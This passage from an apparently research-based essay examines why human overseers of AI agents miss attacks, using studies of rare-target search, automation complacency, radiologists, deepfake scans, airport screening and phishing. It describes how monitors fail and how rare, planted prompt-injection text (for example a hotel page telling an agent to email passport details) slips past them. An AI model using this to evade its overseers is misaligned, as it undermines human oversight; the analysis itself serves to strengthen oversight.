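Telling people after every display whether they were right makes the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which Caruso and colleagues think strengthens the habit of answering "absent". They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workers who seldom learn of their mistakes. Overseers seldom learn of theirs either, but whenever they approve a request and nothing bad seems to follow, they may take that as confirmation that they were right, even if they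 have just let an attack through.

### How strict an overseer should be

It can be rational to become stricter when attacks are rare. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that keeps the expected cost of errors as low as possible. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and suppose that each request gives the overseer some amount of evidence of harm, x. For harmless requests, x follows a bell curve centred on 0. For harmful ones, it follows a curve of the same shape centred on d′. The overseer should stop a request when letting it pass has the higher expected cost:

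p × f₁(x) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × f₀(x) × (cost of a false alarm)

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the heights of the harmful and harmless curves at x, and each cost is the difference between getting that kind of request wrong and getting it right. Rearranging, the overseer should stop the request when the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) exceeds a threshold, β:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)]

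Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln[(cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)]

For these two curves, the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) is d′ × (x − d′/2). The criterion c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, which is x − d′/2. At the threshold, therefore, d′ × c = ln β, and

c = ln β / d′

The catch rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

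For an overseer with a d′ of 2, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, ln β and c are both 0 when half of all requests are harmful. When 10% are harmful, ln β is ln 9, or about 2.20, and c is 1.10. When 1% are harmful, ln β is ln 99, or about 4.60, and c is 2.30.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Ideal c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
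| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

In all four cases, the overseer is equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But when a missed attack and a false alarm count as equally bad and 1% of requests are harmful, the ideal overseer catches only about one of the ten attacks in every 1,000 requests. This overseer makes about 9.5 errors per 1,000 requests, barely fewer than the ten made by someone who approves everything without looking.

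Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is unrealistic if a miss means a stolen bank balance and a false alarm means a short delay. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel, c returns to 0 and the catch rate returns to 84%. The overseer then catches about eight of the ten attacks but also stops about 157 of the 990 harmless requests, or roughly 19 false alarms for every attack caught.

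Higher sensitivity (d′) avoids much of that trade-off. If 1% of requests are harmful, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, raising d′ from 2 to 3 increases the catch rate at the best threshold from 10% to 49%, while the false alarm rate stays near 0.1%.

People don't follow the formula exactly. Fleck and Mitroff's participants shifted c by about 0.8 between common and rare tools, while the ideal shift was about 1.0 if both errors were equally bad. Payoffs also influence people, though perhaps less than they should. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. Telling overseers that missing an attack would be very harmful may not offset the effect of months without an attack.

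### Ultra-rare items and malicious emails

Most laboratory studies of rare targets use prevalence levels of 2% to 5%, but attacks on an AI agent may be far rarer. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much lower levels in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

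Rare items might be harder to find for other reasons, such as players having had little chance to learn what they look like. That explanation would apply to overseers too, because a new kind of attack is unfamiliar as well as rare. The game also shows that people can respond to how rare a particular kind of target is, not only to how often they find any target. So an overseer who regularly stops suspicious pop-ups could still be poor at catching a planted line in a build file.

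In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the prevalence effect with malicious emails. In a simulated clerical job, each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Across the three rates, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

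At the 1% rate, each person saw three attacks, compared with 15 and 60 at the higher rates. Missing one took a third off a person's score, so only the group average is informative at that rate. The participants were also handling the email themselves, whereas an overseer would be watching an agent do it. Still, the task is closer to oversight than searching for hammers is, because people had to judge messages while doing a job.

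Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox". As automatic filters remove more attacks, the human operator becomes more likely to miss those that remain. They also consider that someone might create this situation on purpose, to defeat the operator instead of the filter. An attacker who sent very few malicious messages would benefit because each target would be used to harmless ones.

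### Reliable machines

In experiments on automation, overseers also miss failures because they have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people operate a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The automation sometimes failed to deal with an engine fault, and the person was supposed to notice and step in. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others.

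After about 20 minutes of handling several tasks, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation had variable reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. But people who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. Complacency in this sense therefore came from people shifting their attention to other tasks when the automated one seemed not to need it, rather than from general laziness.

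In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey extended this explanation to automation bias. Research on complacency had mostly studied people monitoring machines, while research on automation bias had studied people receiving advice from them. People who receive advice may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or may follow a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both complacency and automation bias come from paying too little attention to the information needed to check the machine. Some people look at that information but don't process it properly, like the viewers who looked straight at the gorilla. People also learn to check less when checking too little has no bad consequences.

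Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions didn't prevent it. Under European law, overseers are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, but these results give little reason to think awareness is enough.

Many users of AI agents are like the people with several jobs, because they delegate a task so they can do something else. A person employed only to watch would have no competing tasks, but the watch would be long and dull.

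### Why a better agent gives the overseer a harder job

As an AI agent improves, the failures its overseer is supposed to catch become rarer. In the public attack competition, attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against the weakest model and 0.5% of the time against the strongest. If attackers targeted one task in every 100 and succeeded at those rates, the weakest model would take a harmful action in 85 of every 100,000 tasks, and the strongest in 5.

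If each agent had an ideal overseer with a d′ of 2 who treated a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the weaker agent's overseer would catch about 82% of the harmful actions and let 15 through. The stronger agent's overseer would catch only about 31% and let three or four through. The stronger agent takes 17 times fewer harmful actions, but only about four times fewer get past its overseer. In exchange, its overseer would stop about 0.6% of harmless actions, compared with 14% for the weaker agent's.

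The pair with the better agent is still safer, so using a worse agent to keep the overseer alert would make no sense. But a catch rate measured with the worse agent would greatly overstate what the overseer contributes after an upgrade. Real overseers might do worse than the ideal one, because a long run of good work also gives them reason to pay attention to other things.

The argument applies to overseers who look for harmful actions. Overseers who look for planted text would encounter it as often as before, because an agent that resists more attacks still reads pages that contain it. A filter that blocks malicious pages before they reach the agent makes the text rarer, which puts the overseer in the same position as Sawyer and Hancock's participants at the 1% rate.

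## Tests with radiologists

Radiologists train for years to search images, and a miss can harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit, so they are a good test of whether skill and motivation keep people from overlooking things in plain view. Like overseers, they often look for rare targets. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that no more than 1% of screening mammograms contain malignant tumours. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists also train to detect incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the purpose of the scan, and typically have to report them. An injected instruction is much like an incidental finding for an overseer who is checking an agent's travel bookings.

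Even so, *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) puts the false-negative rate in breast screening at 10% to 20%, essentially unchanged since the early 1990s despite much better equipment.

### Where the misses happen

Kundel and colleagues used eye tracking to divide radiologists' misses into three types. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it too briefly to register it. In a decision error, the radiologist looks long enough to identify the abnormality but dismisses it. These errors correspond to an overseer failing to look at planted text, failing to notice it, or failing to recognise it as planted.

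In ordinary chest X-rays, decision errors are the most common type and search errors the least common, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*. In *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan had seven experienced radiologists look for small lung nodules, which can be early cancers, and tracked the eyes of four of them. The seven missed 27% of the nodules. The four whose eyes were tracked looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, so none of these misses were search errors. In 65% of them, the radiologist looked at the nodule for more than a second, which is usually classed as a decision error. The other 35% were recognition errors.

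CT scans are different because the radiologist scrolls through a stack of images. Diagnostic Imaging describes an experiment in which radiologists spent a little over three minutes on each scan and searched only 27% of the lung on average. Depending on the radiologist, 9% to 45% of the 157 nodules never came near the centre of their gaze. Of the nodules that did, individual radiologists reported 47% to 83%.

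An approval request is more like the chest X-ray, since everything fits on one screen and the overseer will probably look at most of it. A long log of an agent's actions is more like the CT scan. In the log, making the planted text stand out would help only if the overseer reached the right page, and the overseer could still dismiss the text after seeing it.

Manning and colleagues also measured how much each nodule stood out from its background, using its size, contrast and edge sharpness. The nodules that radiologists missed were no less conspicuous than the ones they found. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people can overlook obvious objects, but the range of nodules was too narrow to show that visibility never matters.

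The time radiologists spent looking was more informative. They usually took no more than a second to correctly decide that an area was clear, but they had looked for longer at most of the nodules they wrongly dismissed. Manning and colleagues suggest telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before deciding that nothing is there, the more likely they are to be wrong. Overseers who hesitate before approving a request may also be more likely to be wrong.

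The one-second rule is crude because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists describe their search aloud. Fewer of the misses then counted as decision errors, which suggests that radiologists had often stared at an abnormality without consciously considering it.

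### The gorilla and the breast tumour

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla, about the size of a matchbook, into a lung scan that radiologists were searching for nodules. The gorilla went unnoticed by 83% of the radiologists, though eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it. People with no medical training did worse on the same task, so expertise seemed to help somewhat. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a much larger test, in which only 34 of 699 anaesthesia staff reported a gorilla in a chest X-ray.

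To address the objection that radiologists never need to find gorillas, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, used abnormalities that any radiologist would want to report. They asked 50 radiologists, half of them trainees, to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of seven chest scans. The last scan, from a real patient, also showed a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes, either of which can be a sign of cancer. The mass was 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times as wide as the smallest nodules.

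Of the 50 radiologists, 17 (34%) reported the mass and 35 (70%) reported the lymph nodes. These figures may overstate how many noticed each abnormality, because they come from direct questions about whether the scan showed signs of it. Two of the 17 who reported the mass and three of the 35 who reported the lymph nodes had just said that they had noticed no other medically relevant findings.

Williams and colleagues think radiologists noticed the lymph nodes more often than the breast mass because the lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were searching, while the mass was outside it. Radiologists who missed the mass had looked at it for about half a second on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it, although the evidence for this difference was weak. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and finding more nodules made no detectable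 difference. Radiologists may therefore have done better than untrained people in the gorilla experiment because they found the main task easier, not because they were better at spotting the unexpected.

Williams and colleagues then gave the same scan to 30 other radiologists, along with one normal scan, and asked which abnormalities were present. The choices were lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blocked lung artery and no major findings. This time 29 of 30 (97%) reported the mass and 27 (90%) reported the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either in the normal scan.

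Changing the instructions nearly tripled the catch rate for the breast mass. But besides broadening the search, the new instructions named the breast mass as a possibility. These radiologists also read two scans instead of seven and didn't have to mark nodules one by one. The result supports asking overseers a specific question, such as whether a page contains instructions addressed to the agent. It is weaker evidence for a general reminder to look out for anything unusual, and a list of known attacks won't include new ones.

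Longer lists may also cause false alarms. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists ticked pneumonia for the scan with the breast mass, although Williams and colleagues don't list pneumonia among its abnormalities. If the scan didn't show pneumonia, including it on the list may have prompted them to report it.

Everyone saw the same abnormal scan, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. They had no patient history and couldn't adjust the image as they would at work. In a clinic they might be more careful, but also more tired and interrupted more often. Williams told the University of Utah that many were surprised by what they had missed. So an overseer's confidence that they would notice an attack is poor evidence that they would.

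### Satisfaction of search

Finding one abnormality can make a radiologist more likely to miss another in the same image. Tuddenham described this in 1962 and thought radiologists stopped looking because the first find satisfied them. The effect became known as satisfaction of search. Adamo and colleagues report that it can account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of reading.

Berbaum and colleagues introduced the standard test in 1990. They took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and made copies with an artificial nodule added. Radiologists detected the original abnormality less well when the nodule was present, and since the copies were otherwise identical, only the nodule could explain the difference. Adamo, Cain, Mitroff and other psychologists later studied the effect in people with no medical training, who searched for letter Ts among shapes resembling Ls. They call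 it a "subsequent search miss", a name that doesn't presuppose a cause.

A 1991 study by Berbaum and colleagues challenged Tuddenham's own explanation, that radiologists end their search early after a first find. It found that they spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats this as disproving the explanation, but total time includes the time spent examining the first find. In a 2013 experiment with CT scans, Berbaum and colleagues measured that time separately and found that an added nodule made people spend 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others.

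Hollingworth and colleagues revived the early-stopping explanation with a task in which people looked for faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Some faces were fairly easy to see and others were hard. Sixty members of the public found 58% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48% when the picture also contained an easy one. Among 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 69% to 50%. People who missed a hard face had searched for about 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one. The drop in detection was also smaller among members of the public who searched longer after finding a first face.

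Earlier laboratory experiments had often exaggerated the effect. Researchers counted only the displays in which people found the easy target first, and so left out those in which the hard target happened to be easy enough to find first. The remaining displays were harder than average. Becker and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 by calculating how often people should find the hard target after the easy one if the first find did no harm:

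expected rate = (P × q) / (P × q + 1 − P)

In the forest experiment, P is the share of hard faces that people found when those faces appeared alone. Among pictures where people found both faces, q is the share in which they found the easy one first. The term P × q represents pictures in which people find the easy face and then the hard one, and 1 − P represents those in which they miss the hard one. The public's average figures, 0.58 for P and about 0.88 for q, give an expected rate of about 55%, but the actual rate was 46%. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66% and the actual rate was 47%. The effect therefore remains after the correction, although 18 people is a small group.

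Stopping early may also have been fairly sensible. A hard face appeared in 12 of the 36 pictures that contained an easy face (one in three), compared with 12 of the 24 that didn't (one in two). Participants didn't know these numbers, but Stothart and Brockmole found in 2019 that people who expected a second target searched longer for it.

Early stopping can't fully explain why radiologists miss a second abnormality, because they often look at it and still miss it. In one chest X-ray experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. A first find may bias people towards similar targets. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so this bias doesn't fully explain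 the misses either.

Finding the first target might also use up working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the display as soon as they found it. Clutter around a second target also made people more likely to miss it, though clutter around a lone target made no difference. Adamo and colleagues propose that people keep an image of the first target in mind, which occupies memory and draws their attention to similar things, but this theory is largely untested.

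Another explanation is that people become more cautious about reporting anything else. In Berbaum's early X-ray experiments, the added nodule reduced hits without reducing false alarms, so radiologists had become worse at telling abnormalities from normal tissue. Later experiments with digital chest images mostly found that false alarms fell along with hits. If an added nodule lowers a radiologist's hit rate from 70% to 55% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 4%, for example, sensitivity (d′) stays at about 1.8 or 1.9, while the criterion (c), which is higher when the radiologist is more cautious, rises from about 0.4 to 0.8. Nobody has explained why the later results differed, but a change in viewing time doesn't seem to be the reason.

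An overseer could make the same mistake. Suppose an agent drafts an itinerary with the wrong arrival time, and the hotel page beside it contains an injected instruction to email the traveller's passport details to a stranger. After correcting the time, the overseer may feel that they have finished checking and stop reading. If they read on, they may look for more wrong times, or still be thinking about the connecting train when they reach the instruction. Having just raised one problem, they may also be reluctant to query a sentence that only looks slightly odd.

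The radiology experiments didn't involve reading text, so they can't show how often this would happen. But they give some reason to finish dealing with the first error, remove it from the screen, and then check the page again as if it were new.

Pointing out suspicious areas has not reliably reduced these misses. Adamo and colleagues report that software that marked suspicious areas on X-rays made no difference in one experiment, and that injecting a dye to highlight possible abnormalities increased the misses. The researchers who tested the dye suspected that it drew attention away from everything it didn't highlight. A tool that highlights one suspicious passage for an overseer could have the same effect.

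### Tampered and artificial scans

The abnormalities in these experiments were real or harmless additions, but other researchers have tested whether radiologists notice scans altered to deceive them. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add cancers to some lung scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read the scans without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and gave a clean result for about 96% of those with a tumour removed. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports the second figure as 94%.

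After the radiologists learned of the attack, added tumours still fooled them 70% of the time and removed tumours 90%. One radiologist found a pattern that exposed several fakes, so training might help. But the radiologists also mistook many untouched scans for tampered ones and had little confidence in their answers. The percentages are rough because only three radiologists took part.

Adding and removing tumours test different things. The radiologists noticed the added tumours but mistook them for real ones, just as an overseer might read a planted policy notice and believe it. A well-removed tumour leaves almost nothing to see, like the agent's summary that omits the deadline notice, so a warning would do little to help someone reading the scan or the summary.

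A study published in *Radiology* in March 2026 tested more radiologists, using wholly artificial X-rays. *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (Iversen, 2026) reports that 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries looked at 264 images, half of them made by AI. At first the radiologists thought they were rating the technical quality of images, some of which came from ChatGPT. When then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images, according to Healthcare in Europe. Once they knew that some images were artificial, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92%, according to the imaging vendor RT Medical.

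The figures of 41% before the warning and 75% after it measure different things, so they don't show how much the warning improved detection. The 41% seems to be the share of radiologists who mentioned fakes at all, since 7 of 17 is 41%. The 75% is the share of images that they classified correctly, and guessing would have given about 50%. Most radiologists didn't raise the possibility of fakes before the warning, even when a question invited them to, but they could often pick out the fakes when asked to.

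Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a 2026 press release from the Radiological Society of North America. An older test gave a less encouraging result. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, ten radiologists and five orthopaedic surgeons judged 60 knee X-rays, knowing that some were fake. Average accuracy was 61% overall and 59% among the radiologists.

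These tests contain far more fakes than a hospital would see. If the radiologists in the 2026 study were equally accurate on real and fake images, they caught 75% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 25% of the real images, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. If only one image in 1,000 were fake, they would wrongly flag about 333 real images for every fake they caught. No hospital would accept that, so the radiologists would have to require stronger evidence before calling an image fake, and they would catch fewer fakes. A warning is therefore likely to work better during a short test than as a permanent notice.

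### Wrong advice from an AI system

Radiologists increasingly work with AI systems that suggest a diagnosis. If a manipulated image misleads the system, the radiologist who checks its advice is acting as an overseer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when such advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product but actually made up by the researchers. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

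| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the experts were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but still less than half the time. Testing the groups only with correct suggestions would have missed this difference. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months.

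The drop compares wrong advice with right advice, which may itself have helped, rather than with unaided reading, so it doesn't isolate the harm that wrong advice does. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The 12 errors in 40 could bias the result in either direction. So many mistakes should have given the radiologists a chance to learn not to trust the system, and a more reliable one might make them less vigilant. But if the test resembled ordinary reading, nobody told them when a suggestion was wrong, so they may not have realised how often it happened.

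A smaller experiment did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experts may therefore be able to resist false alarms fully, at least when they can look at the marked spot and judge it, but three experts reading ten scans each are too few to be sure.

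Experience thus seems to help people resist a wrong suggestion more than it helps them notice a breast mass that nobody mentioned. This may be because a suggestion gives the expert something definite to check. An overseer who knows the work well might therefore be good at rejecting an agent's bad proposal but no better than a beginner at spotting the planted text that caused it.

Telling clinicians that an AI system is unreliable doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. AI can also change readers' confidence without changing their readings. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists could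 revise their readings after seeing an AI system's output. They changed ratings for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

That is a particular danger with manipulated inputs, because the same image can deceive both the AI and the person checking it. Mirsky and colleagues also ran their altered scans through a lung cancer screening model based on the winner of a million-dollar competition, and the scans fooled it too. A radiologist who doubted an added tumour would then have seen the software detect it as well.

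## Field records from airport screening and email security

Unlike the radiology experiments, airports and large employers can study people at their real jobs by inserting harmless imitations of threats into their work and recording what happens. Like overseers of AI agents, these staff face opponents who are trying to get past them.

### How baggage screening works

A baggage screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, then clears each bag or sends it for a hand search or a test for traces of explosives. At one airport this decision took less than four seconds on average. A threat is harder to find when it is seen from an awkward angle, when other objects lie over it, or when the bag is cluttered or dense, according to *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger,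 2025).

Real bombs are rare, and the prevalence effect makes rare targets easy to miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system responds at once. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three messages. The first confirms that the screener found a projected threat, and the screener then inspects the same bag again without it. The second reports a missed projected threat. The third appears when the screener raised an alarm but TIP had added nothing, and staff then inspect the bag further because the threat may be real.

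TIP gives screeners more threats to find and quick feedback on whether they found them. It also shows their employer what share of the projected threats each screener found. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose share falls below a set threshold.

### What TIP records can and can't show

The records are enormous. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many projected threats it takes to score a screener fairly. The reliability of a score is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people, as opposed to luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

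k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In the first half-year, 93 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. Four times as many would give about 0.9, the level psychologists recommend for decisions about someone's job. Ten projected threats would give only about 0.2. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

The scores also predict performance outside TIP. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners with higher TIP scores found these more often. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. A TIP score of 90% therefore doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

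Buser and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the covert tests and estimated that an average screener would find a gun about 82% of the time in the easiest tests and about 35% in the hardest. Airport staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the results, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, a real attacker would try to make the gun hard to detect.

Familiarity with the images probably inflates TIP scores. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures, showing about 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced as little as a tenth of them each year. Scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from recognizing the images. Some projected threats also look fake, for instance when a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta and colleagues found such flaws in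 about one image in six. After testing 83 screeners, they estimated that fixing threats that lay at odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

TIP records contain no real misses, because nobody records the real weapons that get through. They also lack a usable false alarm rate. Screeners stop many bags for good reasons, such as an oversized bottle of liquid, and the system at this airport only counted the bags they stopped. A high score may therefore only mean that a screener stops many bags. Some US records also have gaps. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, charts the share of airports that reported no TIP data between 2009 and 2014.

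If every threat that screeners encounter is a fictional one added by TIP, they may learn to assume that a bag is safe once TIP indicates that it added nothing. A screener could then correctly raise an alarm over a real bomb and dismiss the alarm moments later. The 2025 analysis recommends frequent covert tests with real objects, partly so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

### Rare threats and long sessions

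In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested whether newly trained US screeners also miss rare targets. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set and remained so in the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the fifth set came too soon after the fourth to show how long the benefit would last. But the result supports the idea behind TIP, that finding more threats keeps people ready to report them.

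European rules require screeners to take a break or change tasks after inspecting images continuously for 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, could not trace this limit to any research on baggage screening. An airport security expert told them it probably came from laboratory work on vigilance.

In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez used threat image projection (TIP) records to examine whether screeners' detection fell during sessions of up to 30 minutes. It didn't fall at a slow pace. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, they missed 6% of projected threats at first, 8% after 20 minutes and 13% after 30.

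In the 2023 study, researchers tested longer sessions at an international airport for 18 weeks. They analysed data from 22 screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 who kept to about 20. The two groups found almost the same share of projected threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the long-session group, detection held steady over time at low and average workloads but fell when images came quickly. At a workload one standard deviation above average, detection in the study's model fell from about 87% fairly early in a session to about 81% fairly late. Screeners also made faster decisions and sent fewer bags for searching as a session went on. This could mean they were demanding more evidence, but the researchers couldn't be sure without false alarm rates.

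Both studies found that screeners do worse when a fast pace is combined with a long session, but they support different limits on session length. The figures from Meuter and Lacherez support stopping at about 20 minutes when screeners are busy. Buser and colleagues propose allowing 30 or 40 minutes, because only 15% of the images at their airport came at a pace they counted as high. They also set a higher threshold for a high pace. Their long-session group averaged roughly seven images a minute, which Meuter and Lacherez would have classed as busy, yet it showed no clear decline.

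Working conditions may explain the difference. The screeners in the 2023 study sat in a room away from the checkpoint and could stop when they felt tired. Their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the study provides less evidence about the last part of the hour. The sample was also too small to rule out a fall of three or four percentage points, even at an average pace.

In an earlier simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no drop in performance over 60 minutes, with or without breaks. But one image in eight contained a target, far more than screeners see at work. The 20-minute limit therefore looks reasonable for a fast-moving queue, if cautious for a quiet room.

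In the 2023 study, differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as session time, workload, time of day and date combined. Employers may therefore gain more from choosing and training the right people than from enforcing breaks.

### Covert tests at US checkpoints

Government tests of airport screening in the United States have produced much worse results than the tests at the European airport. In 2015 ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got past security in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports* says that government officials confirmed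 the figures to CNN.

The department never published those figures itself. Its inspector general told Congress that November that the latest results were "disappointing and troubling", but said they were classified as secret, along with any analysis of them and the specific weaknesses the testers had found (*TSA: Security Gaps*, Roth, 2015). News reports had described specialist "red teams" at dozens of airports. Roth told Congress that auditors with no special knowledge or training had run the tests at eight airports, with consistent results. If both accounts refer to the same tests, getting past the checkpoints took no particular expertise.

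Another round of tests followed in 2017. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quote a source who, when asked whether the failure rate was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark." Fox News cites a CBS report that put the rate above 70%. Fortune (2017) reports that the inspector general's office made eight recommendations, which are also classified. These press accounts don't give the number of tests, so the 2017 figure is less certain than the one for 2015.

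Roth's auditors tested the whole checkpoint and found failures in technology and procedures as well as human error, so neither figure is a catch rate for screeners alone. The public doesn't know how many of the failures were due to human error.

That partly explains the gap between these results and the 79% catch rate in Europe, which covers only items in X-rayed bags. The European airport also ran its own tests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US government found that screeners at 40 airports did worse on covert tests run by outside contractors than on earlier tests run by local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The local tests may have been easier, or screeners may have heard about them in advance. A company that tests its own overseers could get similarly flattering results.

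### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff imitation phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), measured the effect of this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US health system, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. The health system randomly divided staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them.

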